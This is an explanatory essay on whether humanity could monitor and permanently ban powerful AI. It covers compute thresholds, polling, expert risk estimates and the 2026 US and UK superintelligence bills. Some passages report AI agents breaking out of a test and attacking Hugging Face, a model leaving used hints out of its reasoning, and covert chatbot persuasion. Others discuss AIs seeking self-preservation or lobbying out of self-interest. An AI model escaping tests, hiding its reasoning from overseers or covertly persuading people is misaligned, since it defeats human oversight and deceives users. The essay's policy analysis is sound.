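# A Cultural Plateau: Whether Humanity Would Monitor and Ban Powerful AI

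## What a cultural plateau is and what it would require

A cultural plateau is a possible future in which artificial intelligence (AI) never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, because humanity bans the research that would take it there. The term comes from *AI Survival Stories*, a 2025 paper in *Philosophy of AI* by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. The plateau is called "cultural" because a collective choice, rather than a scientific limit, stops AI from advancing.

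The three philosophers start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject one of these premises. The philosophers consider four "survival stories", each an account of how one of the premises turns out false.

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
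- **Cultural plateau:** the science would allow it, but humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI arrives, and its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** extremely powerful AI arrives, and people reliably detect and disable any system that aims at their destruction.

"Extremely powerful" here means capable enough to threaten human survival, which may require less capability than the phrase suggests. Cappelen and colleagues think that millions of AIs of merely human ability might pose such a threat if they were put in charge of weapons and much of the economy. A ban aimed only at superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) could therefore allow AI that threatens human survival.

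The paper treats the four stories as layers of safety, of which humanity needs only one to hold, and considers how likely each layer is to hold if the earlier ones have failed. For a cultural plateau, the question is therefore how likely a lasting ban is in a world where researchers could build the dangerous systems if nobody stopped them.

The idea of a cultural plateau predates the term. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) examined the argument that machines more intelligent than people would design still more intelligent machines, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". He listed what might prevent this even if people were able to start it: disasters, disinclination and active prevention, perhaps by legal, financial and military means. He thought the most likely obstacle was a lack of will to start the explosion, or a will to prevent it, but he doubted that active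 prevention could succeed indefinitely.

### A halt with no end date

That doubt matters a good deal, because Cappelen and colleagues want a ban that would protect humanity for thousands of years. The standard is severe, but it is hard to see how a lower one would do. A ban does not make powerful AI impossible. The knowledge of how to build it stays in the world, and so do the reasons for wanting it, which means that a ban that holds for eighty years and then lapses has postponed the danger by eighty years. Small risks also accumulate. Suppose that a ban has a 1% chance of collapsing in any given year. It then has a 37% chance of lasting a century and roughly a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a millennium. (Cappelen and colleagues make the point about accumulating risk when they discuss oversight, but it applies to a ban just as well.)

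The paper therefore requires the ban to be an equilibrium, meaning an arrangement that the people living under it have lasting reasons to keep. It applies the same test to the other survival stories. In one example, a company builds very intelligent AIs that promptly leave the Earth and harm nobody. AI companies would then go back to trying to build systems they could exploit, so the good outcome would not last. To pass the test, a ban has to stay attractive long after the fright or argument that produced it has faded.

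A plateau differs from a pause, which ends on a date or when some condition is met. Most current proposals are for pauses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as an extinction threat. The treaty's halt might last decades, but it would end once developers could proceed safely. The paper cites a public statement, signed by tens of thousands of people in late 2025, that also sets conditions for ending the prohibition it calls for. Scientists would first have to agree broadly that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep control of it, and the public would have to be strongly in favour.

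The companies' own slowdowns are looser still. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was slowing the scaling of some of its most advanced training runs. A month later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. None of this amounts to a plateau, but a pause could become one if nobody ever met its condition, or if a generation that grew up under it saw no reason to lift it.

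### What a ban would act on

A ban on powerful AI is conceivable only because producing the most capable systems, called frontier models, takes an industrial plant as well as ideas.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) explains how developers make modern AI systems. An ordinary computer program is a list of instructions, whereas a modern AI system is a neural network, a structure of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. To train it, developers set it a task, such as predicting the next piece of a text, and score the result. Software then adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers don't write the resulting abilities by hand and often fail to predict them.

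A model's training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train it. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication. Aguirre put the training of the leading models of early 2025 at about 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> operations. He estimates that doing that many by hand would take around a billion years if every person on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break.

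Companies finish this work in months by running thousands of specialised chips in parallel. Computing capacity is usually measured in H100s, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026. A data centre that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020.

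Developing a leading model now costs billions of dollars, and according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), only five companies have been able to spend that much. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence laboratory and SpaceXAI) together used the equivalent of about 6 million H100s at the end of 2025. The world's total stock had just passed 15 million, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported. Only a handful of companies make the chips. A ban enacted today would therefore apply to few companies, and they could be traced through their buildings and electricity use.

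A natural way to write a ban is therefore to set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Scher and colleagues would prohibit new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, and that the largest training run it knew of by mid-2026, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The proposed limit is about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4 and a five-hundredth of that used for Grok 4.

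The threshold is so low partly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need, and partly because of algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed for a given capability. A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations some years from now will be more capable than one trained with 10<sup>24</sup> today, perhaps much more. A fixed threshold therefore allows stronger and stronger systems as time passes, which is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms as well as the use of chips. Over the thousands of years that a plateau requires, preventing dangerous systems would probably depend mostly on the research restriction.

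### Three places to draw the line

Cappelen and colleagues describe three lines that a ban could draw, each more radical than the one before.

**No AI beyond the present level.** People would keep the systems they have, and the law would forbid research into stronger ones. People would give up least under this version, and they would give up less the more AI had improved before the ban, because they would keep better systems. In December 2026 those systems would be very good. OpenAI says that its researchers get 3.1 days of machine work for every day they work themselves. Pachocki has described colleagues watching a recent model resolve, one after another, mathematical questions they had long thought about. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index of general capability with 166 points, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.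 The top score has been rising by 14 points a year.

Cappelen and colleagues see a problem in how fuzzy the line between legal and illegal AI would be. A law might allow current systems and forbid "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, but Aguirre notes that the term has never had a settled meaning. By one report, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined it by how much money the AI could make. Even "the present level" is unclear, since OpenAI has a stronger model in-house than any it has released.

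A numerical measure would help, but it is unclear which one to use. In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' perplexity scores, which measure how well a model predicts text it was not trained on, and proposed them as a basis for common limits among developers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the idea but pointed out that the score captures only the first stage of training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but score about the same, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from the later stages. A 2023 law that set GPT-4's perplexity as the limit would therefore have allowed most of that progress.

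**No machine learning.** Cappelen and colleagues' reasoning is that the danger comes from optimisation algorithms, the procedures that adjust the weights, which all machine learning uses. This line would be much sharper, but it would also ban a lot of technology that threatens nobody, including image recognition, voice assistants and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It still isn't perfectly sharp, because a statistician drawing a trend line also fits numbers to data to reduce an error. And it would leave at least one other route open, since people might reach human-level AI by copying a human brain in software, neuron by neuron, as Chalmers pointed out in 2010.

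**No artificial computation.** A law could go further and outlaw, for example, programming languages. This would block every way of building powerful AI that uses a computer, but people would also have to give up banking, telecommunications and most of modern science as they now practise them. It is hard to imagine an electorate or a dictator accepting that loss to prevent a danger that has not yet appeared.

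The fuzzier lines are easy to adopt but also easy to cross gradually. The sharp ones would require giving up so much that every generation would have a strong motive to repeal them, so neither kind suits an equilibrium. Perhaps the most workable option is an intermediate one that Cappelen and colleagues mention, a ban on producing any chip that could train a sufficiently powerful model. This would leave ordinary computing alone and apply to a physical object that is hard to make. For enforcement, they imagine either a treaty like those against chemical weapons or a strong taboo like the one around human cloning and eugenics.

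### Obstacles and paths

They see three obstacles to any such ban. The first is that the world does not agree that AI threatens its existence. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in an interview some time before the models of 2026, "We don't have clear and present danger." The second is the temptation to build advanced AI, which has obvious commercial uses and which engineers enjoy building for its own sake. This temptation grows as AI is used more. The third is that society may reach a point of no return, where it depends on AI too much to give up developing it further.

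The remaining obstacle is the race to build the most powerful AI. Whoever builds it first stands to gain vast rewards, while the risk falls on everyone, and a party that stops only lets its rivals build it instead. This is a collective action problem, in which each party gains by acting in a way that leaves all of them worse off. It can defeat a ban even if every party agrees about the danger. When Chalmers discussed the matter with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, their consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent human-level AI, since that would only make it more likely that a foreign power would build it first.

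How might a ban come about regardless? Cappelen and colleagues offer three paths.

In *sophisticated reflection*, people think the matter through, debate it and conclude that extremely powerful AI is too dangerous to build. The precedent is the abolition of chattel slavery. Leaders might also ban further development out of self-interest, because it could upset an order that favours them. But a leader who sees AI as a source of power may prefer to keep it.

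In *AI persuasion*, AI systems persuade humanity to adopt the ban, perhaps because they do not want to be superseded by improved versions. Chalmers had raised the similar possibility that AIs might be intelligent enough to see that creating successors was against their interests. This scenario would require lucky timing, because the systems would need enough influence to change every major government's policy while still being too weak to pose the danger that the ban is meant to prevent.

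In *accidents*, a disaster or near-disaster convinces people of the danger and gives rival governments an obvious measure to agree on, such as a ban on the capability that caused the harm. Writers on AI call such an event a warning shot.

Whichever path it took, a ban would have to get through several steps, and failure at any one of them would be enough to lose it. Humanity needs only one of the four layers of safety to hold, but this particular layer holds only if every part of it does. If there were five steps and each had a 70% chance of success given the ones before, a lasting ban would come about roughly one time in six. The steps are these:

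1. Enough of the people with the power to decide must come to believe that powerful AI is dangerous, and that the danger outweighs the benefits.
2. Governments must turn that belief into law, either through ordinary politics, against the interests that profit from continued development, or in the aftermath of an accident.
3. Rival states, above all the United States and China, must agree to stop together.
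4. A monitoring regime, meaning the institutions and technical checks that detect breaches, must work well enough for each state to trust that the others have stopped.
5. The ban must survive changes of government, advances in technology and the fading of whatever fear produced it, for a very long time.

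## Agreement that powerful AI is dangerous

A ban requires people to accept a definite loss now to avoid a harm that nobody has yet seen. Companies would forgo profits, patients might wait longer for treatments, and governments would forgo a source of military and economic power. A determined government could perhaps impose these losses on a handful of companies for a few years, but it could hardly impose them for generations on voters who thought the danger was imaginary. It could not impose them at all on a rival state that thought the same.

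Discussions of public opinion often conflate three attitudes: thinking that AI is dangerous, thinking that the danger outweighs the benefits, and caring enough to vote on it or, for a politician, to fight over it. A ban needs all three in the people with the power to decide, but a person can hold some without the others. Evan Hubinger, for example, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10% while working as an alignment science lead at Anthropic, which builds AI, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

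### How many people believe it

Most Americans say that AI might threaten humanity, but the size of the majority depends on how strong a claim the question asks them to endorse. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned in September that future AI could threaten human survival. Public First offered graded answers when it polled 2,064 adults for Politico in the same month. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one, a total of 63%.

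Stronger wording brings the numbers down. In an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction, as The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) puts the share of registered voters who think extinction likely at 27%. So perhaps three in ten Americans treat extinction as a serious prospect, and at least as many again are uneasy about it. (Some of the unease may be fresh, since the September polls followed closely on the researcher Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic. The Argument's poll is from May and June.)

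A ban would have to cover the world, though, and opinion abroad is less clear, so the American figures should not be taken as world opinion. Public First put the same questions to more than 2,000 people in each of six countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. Between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity (Irtafax, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, 2026). But these are all rich Western countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) summarised a Gallup survey of 37 countries in which optimism about AI outweighed concern, with high levels of worry in the West.

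### What they would do about it

About two-thirds of Americans support a pause on advanced AI when pollsters describe one and ask for a yes or a no. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that, of 1,509 adults surveyed in the summer of 2025, 67% favoured and 16% opposed a temporary pause on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place". *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for restrictions on AI, reports that 64% favoured an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe.

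Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, came closest to asking about a plateau. In September 2026 it asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that would pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently. Overall, 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, 63% supported it. The result is hard to interpret because respondents could only accept or reject the temporary pause and the permanent ban together.

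Unlike these questions, Public First's asked respondents to choose between pausing further development to reduce the risks, because AI was already good enough, and continuing it for the sake of significant benefits. Americans chose the pause by 48% to 31%, with the rest undecided. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reported that support for a pause across the six countries ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain. Support falls further when people can choose something milder than a halt. When Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options for the pace of development, 30% would stop work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% would only slow down. In a survey of 2,051 adults reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought that the United States had to develop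 AI to compete, and to do it faster than China, and they expected medical and scientific breakthroughs from it.

The clearest evidence on wording comes from a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The pollsters made voters choose between pairs of policies. A ban on systems more powerful than today's lost to mandatory safety standards by 66% to 21%. When the only alternative was no regulation at all, a temporary ban won by 63% to 17%. Another pair of questions concerned a local data centre, with the wording of the ban identical in both. 57% would ban the data centre if it operated under no AI-specific rules, but only 38% would do so if it came with safeguards. Much of the apparent support for bans seems to be opposition to having no rules. (The standards option did have a flattering description, since it mentioned preventing bioweapons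 and keeping AI under human control.)

In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that they can control it, which is more encouraging for a plateau than the 21%. Agree-or-disagree questions tend to inflate agreement, so the true figure is probably lower. Still, this condition would amount to a ban if nobody could show control, and many people who reject a "ban" would apparently accept it in that form. They might change their minds once they saw that the condition would not be met.

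People also have something to lose from a ban. In the ABC poll, 57% said that AI was bad for society, but 50% said that it was good for them personally. People would keep much of that benefit if a ban left present systems in use, but not if it covered machine learning itself. None of these polls shows that people would accept the broader ban.

### How much they care

Believing that AI might end humanity does not seem to affect how most people vote. The Argument's pollsters asked 3,008 registered voters to name their two most important issues, and 6% included AI. Of all the voters, 27% thought extinction likely, but 25% thought so and left AI off their list, so only about 2% both expected extinction and treated AI as a top issue. Most of the 6% who named AI therefore did not think extinction likely, and presumably had jobs, data centres or something else in mind.

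Other polls show the same gap with less demanding questions. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote in the November congressional elections, compared with 84% for the economy. AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues, just behind gun policy. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults told the AP-NORC polling centre it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But when AP-NORC asked registered voters what Congress should make a high priority, only about 4 in 10 chose new AI laws, compared with 8 in 10 for the cost of living, according to National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*.

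In April, 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues, while 93% expected inflation and living costs to be, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026).

Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see it in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. He compares it to abortion, where polls showed that ending the constitutional right was unpopular but did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court had ruled. A low ranking today is decent evidence that argument alone has not been enough so far, but if Jain is right, it is weak evidence of what the ranking would be after a bad year.

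### What experts estimate

AI experts disagree about the danger more than the public does. In late 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered at least part of the largest survey of experts, by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts. Their median probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5%. The mean was much higher, at about 16%, because a minority gave very large numbers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

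The wording of a question also affects experts' answers. Some of the researchers were asked a narrower question about extinction caused by a human failure to control AI. Their median answer was 10%, double the figure for extinction from AI of any cause, even though the narrower event is part of the broader one and so cannot be more likely. These numbers are best read as rough expressions of worry, and they predate the models of 2025 and 2026.

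Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, compared 120 AI researchers with 400 American voters on 18 possible harms. The voters rated the harms as both likelier and graver, and they wanted slower development. The researchers may be better informed, or they may have reason to play down risks that they are themselves creating; Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that their data cannot tell which. (They had invited 8,000 researchers, so the 120 may not be typical either.)

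Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, found two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% of the respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to seek resources and avoid shutdown. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from experts not knowing the argument, and explaining it to them could reduce that disagreement.

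But some evidence suggests that discussion does not help much. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, exchange arguments about existential risks for several months. At the end, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Few people on either side had changed their minds. This makes the path that Cappelen and colleagues call sophisticated reflection less promising, at least if reflection has to work in time.

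### The dispute over extinction

The October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence is notable mainly for its signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, as well as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Obama. The statement lists worries from economic obsolescence to extinction but gives no arguments for them.

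Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody can read an AI's goals from its weights or reliably infer them from good behaviour in training. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and a taste for sugar helped with this in ancestral conditions, but people later invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. An AI might similarly want something only loosely related to what its developers rewarded, and they might learn this only when it had new options. With most such goals, a superintelligence would have better uses for the Earth's matter and energy than keeping people alive, even if it hated no one. Yudkowsky and Soares add that engineers normally learn from failures, but here safety methods must work the first time they are used on a system capable of defeating humanity.

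Hubinger is more moderate than Yudkowsky and Soares. He thinks the risk from present models is low, but says "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence, as quoted in an essay in Common Dreams. His colleague Samuel Marks says that more senior people at AI developers are generally more worried. The level of risk matters for a ban. If building superintelligence means near-certain death, every government has a selfish reason to stop, whatever the benefits. But a government might gamble on a 10% chance of death, particularly if it expects a rival to gamble anyway.

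In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden leap to superhuman power and compare AI to electricity. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners had to rebuild the factories around them. Inventing a method, turning it into products and getting organisations to rely on it are separate stages, and the last is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, an AI gains power only if people give it power, however capable it is, and they can test it on small matters before trusting it with large ones. They can also surround it with audits, access limits and fail-safes that work even if its goals are bad. Narayanan and Kapoor would work on making society resilient, and think that trying to restrict the technology to a few hands would leave everyone more fragile.

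The argument is serious, but its weakest point is the assumption that AI has to wait for institutions to adopt it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the platform Hugging Face without waiting for adoption. Defenders of the normal-technology view can answer that Hugging Face noticed the attack, which is the sort of outside check they recommend. The two sides disagree about whether such checks would hold against much more capable systems, and nobody has a safe way to test this.

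A 2026 essay in Persuasion is blunter in rejecting Andrea Miotti's call, made in an earlier article there, for a treaty banning superintelligence. The essayist argues that intelligence is a range of skills rather than a single measurable quantity, so it makes little sense to speak of machines overtaking people. The essay adds that computers have long helped to write their own programs, and that nearly all processes of improvement level off. It dismisses as preposterous the idea that AI will form its own goals and exterminate people. The essayist thinks AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, since it might produce a universal vaccine or help to deflect an asteroid, and warns that a ban could deprive us of those tools.

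The last point is the strongest because it concerns how to weigh risks against benefits, so it would stand even if the danger were real. The others are weaker. An AI could be dangerous with a few particular skills, such as hacking and biology, without having "intelligence" in any general sense. Improvement surely levels off somewhere, but the essayist gives no reason to think it does so near the human level. The essayist is also reassured that users can read a chatbot's reasoning as it works. But when Anthropic's researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 by slipping hints into questions, the model mentioned in its reasoning only about a quarter of the hints it had used.

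### A president's unsettled view

Voters and experts affect a ban mostly by influencing leaders, and a leader may hold views on AI's dangers loosely, as President Donald Trump's statements show. On 14 September 2026 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. That month he also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. By 4 October he was announcing a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

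In about ten weeks, he went from denying the danger to conceding some of it, but his view of the trade-off hardly changed. In September he resisted a slowdown because China might gain an advantage, and in November he made guardrails conditional on China not gaining one. Almost half of his voters likewise told Public First that America must not fall behind other countries on AI, even if keeping its lead means taking risks. A leader who changes his mind this easily might support a ban after a fright, but he, or a successor like him, might also drop it a few months later.

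### Whether AIs might argue for a ban

Even if people do not persuade each other that powerful AI is dangerous, AI systems might persuade them. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), by the law professor Peter Salib, suggests why an AI might have a motive to do so. Suppose that an AI has goals and can build a better version of itself. The better version would be a new, more powerful agent, and unless the first AI has solved the alignment problem, it cannot be sure that the new one will share its goals. It therefore faces the same threat from its successor that humans face from AI, and a rational AI in that position would decline to improve itself.

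An AI that declined to build its successor would still not be safe, since another company could build one. The AI would face the same collective action problem as human developers and have the same reason to want a rule that binds everyone. Cappelen and colleagues therefore think AIs might argue for a ban.

Salib's argument depends on several assumptions that may be false. An AI might not have lasting goals of its own, or it might care about its task and not about which system completes it. It might be able to increase its abilities without changing its goals, or solve alignment well enough for its own purposes. Present systems are a weak test of the argument, but they do help with AI research when their developers tell them to.

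The evidence is better for the other half of the path, the power to persuade. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are the more interesting result here because they show AI moving people to act, and action is missing on AI risk. They also count somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, though giving to charity is a mild case of that.

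Covert persuasion looks much weaker than open persuasion. In an experiment with 3,160 people, published by Yamil Velez and colleagues in November 2026, a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21. So AIs that wanted a ban would probably do best to argue for it openly, where people could answer them and developers would notice.

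That is a difficulty for this path because developers decide how their models behave. A company that found its model campaigning against the next model would most likely treat this as a fault and retrain it. It could also have the model argue the opposite, that a ban would let China take the lead or deny people cures. Nothing in these experiments suggests AI is more persuasive when it argues for a good cause. An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, with almost 77,000 people in Britain, found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Both sides of a debate about banning AI could use the same technique, but the side that wants to keep developing AI owns the most capable models.

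## Passing a ban through ordinary politics

In September 2026, legislators in two countries proposed outright bans on superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced an American bill on 3 September and Alex Sobel introduced a British one five days later, amid growing fear that powerful systems might escape human control. Neither bill is close to passing, but both are worth reading closely because their drafters have tried to define exactly what is forbidden, which anyone who wants a cultural plateau will eventually have to do.

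### The American bill

Sanders is an independent senator from Vermont, and Casar is a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI.

The ban covers AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. It also covers any AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. The bill would also forbid systems that show any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

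The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. This is ten times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but low enough to cover the leading models of the past three years. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that developers could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one they had not yet released.

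The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set its safety rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The company would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public deployment. So the bill would let AI below the level of superintelligence keep improving under a licensing system.

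A lot would depend on the president, who would appoint the department's staff. A president who disliked the pause could fill the posts quickly and adopt weak rules, while one who neglected the department would unintentionally prolong the pause.

People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compares the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Sanders and Casar also proposed a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and give up its charter.

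Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety systems group, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which shares the sponsors' fears, praised them for acting but wanted "a more measured approach".

The Senate version, S. 5493, went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version, H.R. 10538, went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both are still in committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

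### The British bill

Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reported that ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against extinction risk from AI, wrote the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced.

The draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or render ineffective the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police, with no comparison to human intelligence. Anyone who deliberately developed such a system, or recklessly risked developing one, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally have to order the model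 destroyed. Developers could not defend themselves by showing that they meant well or had followed the industry's voluntary codes.

Much of the draft concerns "precursors", meaning things that bring superintelligence closer. One is computing power, and the home secretary could require large suppliers to keep a register of their customers and how much each one uses. The draft also lists four skills that a model might exercise without meaningful human direction: hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies. Developers would have to take precautions against improving a model in any of these skills, for instance by filtering its training data. Automated AI research, in which AI systems largely run the work of improving AI, would be a crime with the same maximum penalty as building a superintelligence.

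The home secretary could also order a developer to stop work for up to six months at a time, with renewals, if a model's skills were approaching a dangerous level. The developer need not have broken any rule. This may be the draft's most useful power, because a minister could use it without proving that anyone had built a superintelligence. However, a minister who was not worried would not use it.

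Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law because the government controls most of Parliament's time. More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back it. According to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was nonetheless exploring narrower measures against national security risks.

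Seventy is about one in twenty members of the two houses. Sobel also mentions a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians, but they support ControlAI's call for "binding regulations on the most powerful AI", which falls short of a ban. Among parliamentarians, as among the public, stricter measures get less support.

The bill's second reading, when MPs could first debate it, was due on Friday 13 November, but they appear not to have reached it. The Commons debates private members' bills on only a few Fridays a year, and those low on the list usually get no debate. On 19 November the Welsh MP Ben Lake led a debate on regulating advanced AI. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, called it the first on the subject in the Commons chamber, which would be wrong if MPs had debated Sobel's bill the week before. Lake asked for binding rules and for limits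 on "runaway machine intelligence", but a backbench debate does not change the law.

Sobel had argued that his bill would force the government to confront the threat. On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of it. Sobel's bill may not have prompted much of this, since 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributes Burnham's alarm to conversations with the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and with the heads of AI companies.

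Burnham's proposed guardrails are also conditions on further development. They would require that people can tell when an AI is going wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks, and that independent experts check their work. Taken literally, the rule that humans must always keep control would forbid any system that nobody could show to be controllable, which is close to what Sobel wants. A British government with a majority could enact such a rule in weeks, because it faces no filibuster or presidential veto. The obstacle in Britain is the judgement of a few ministers, and the events of Burnham's autumn suggest that their judgement can change quickly.

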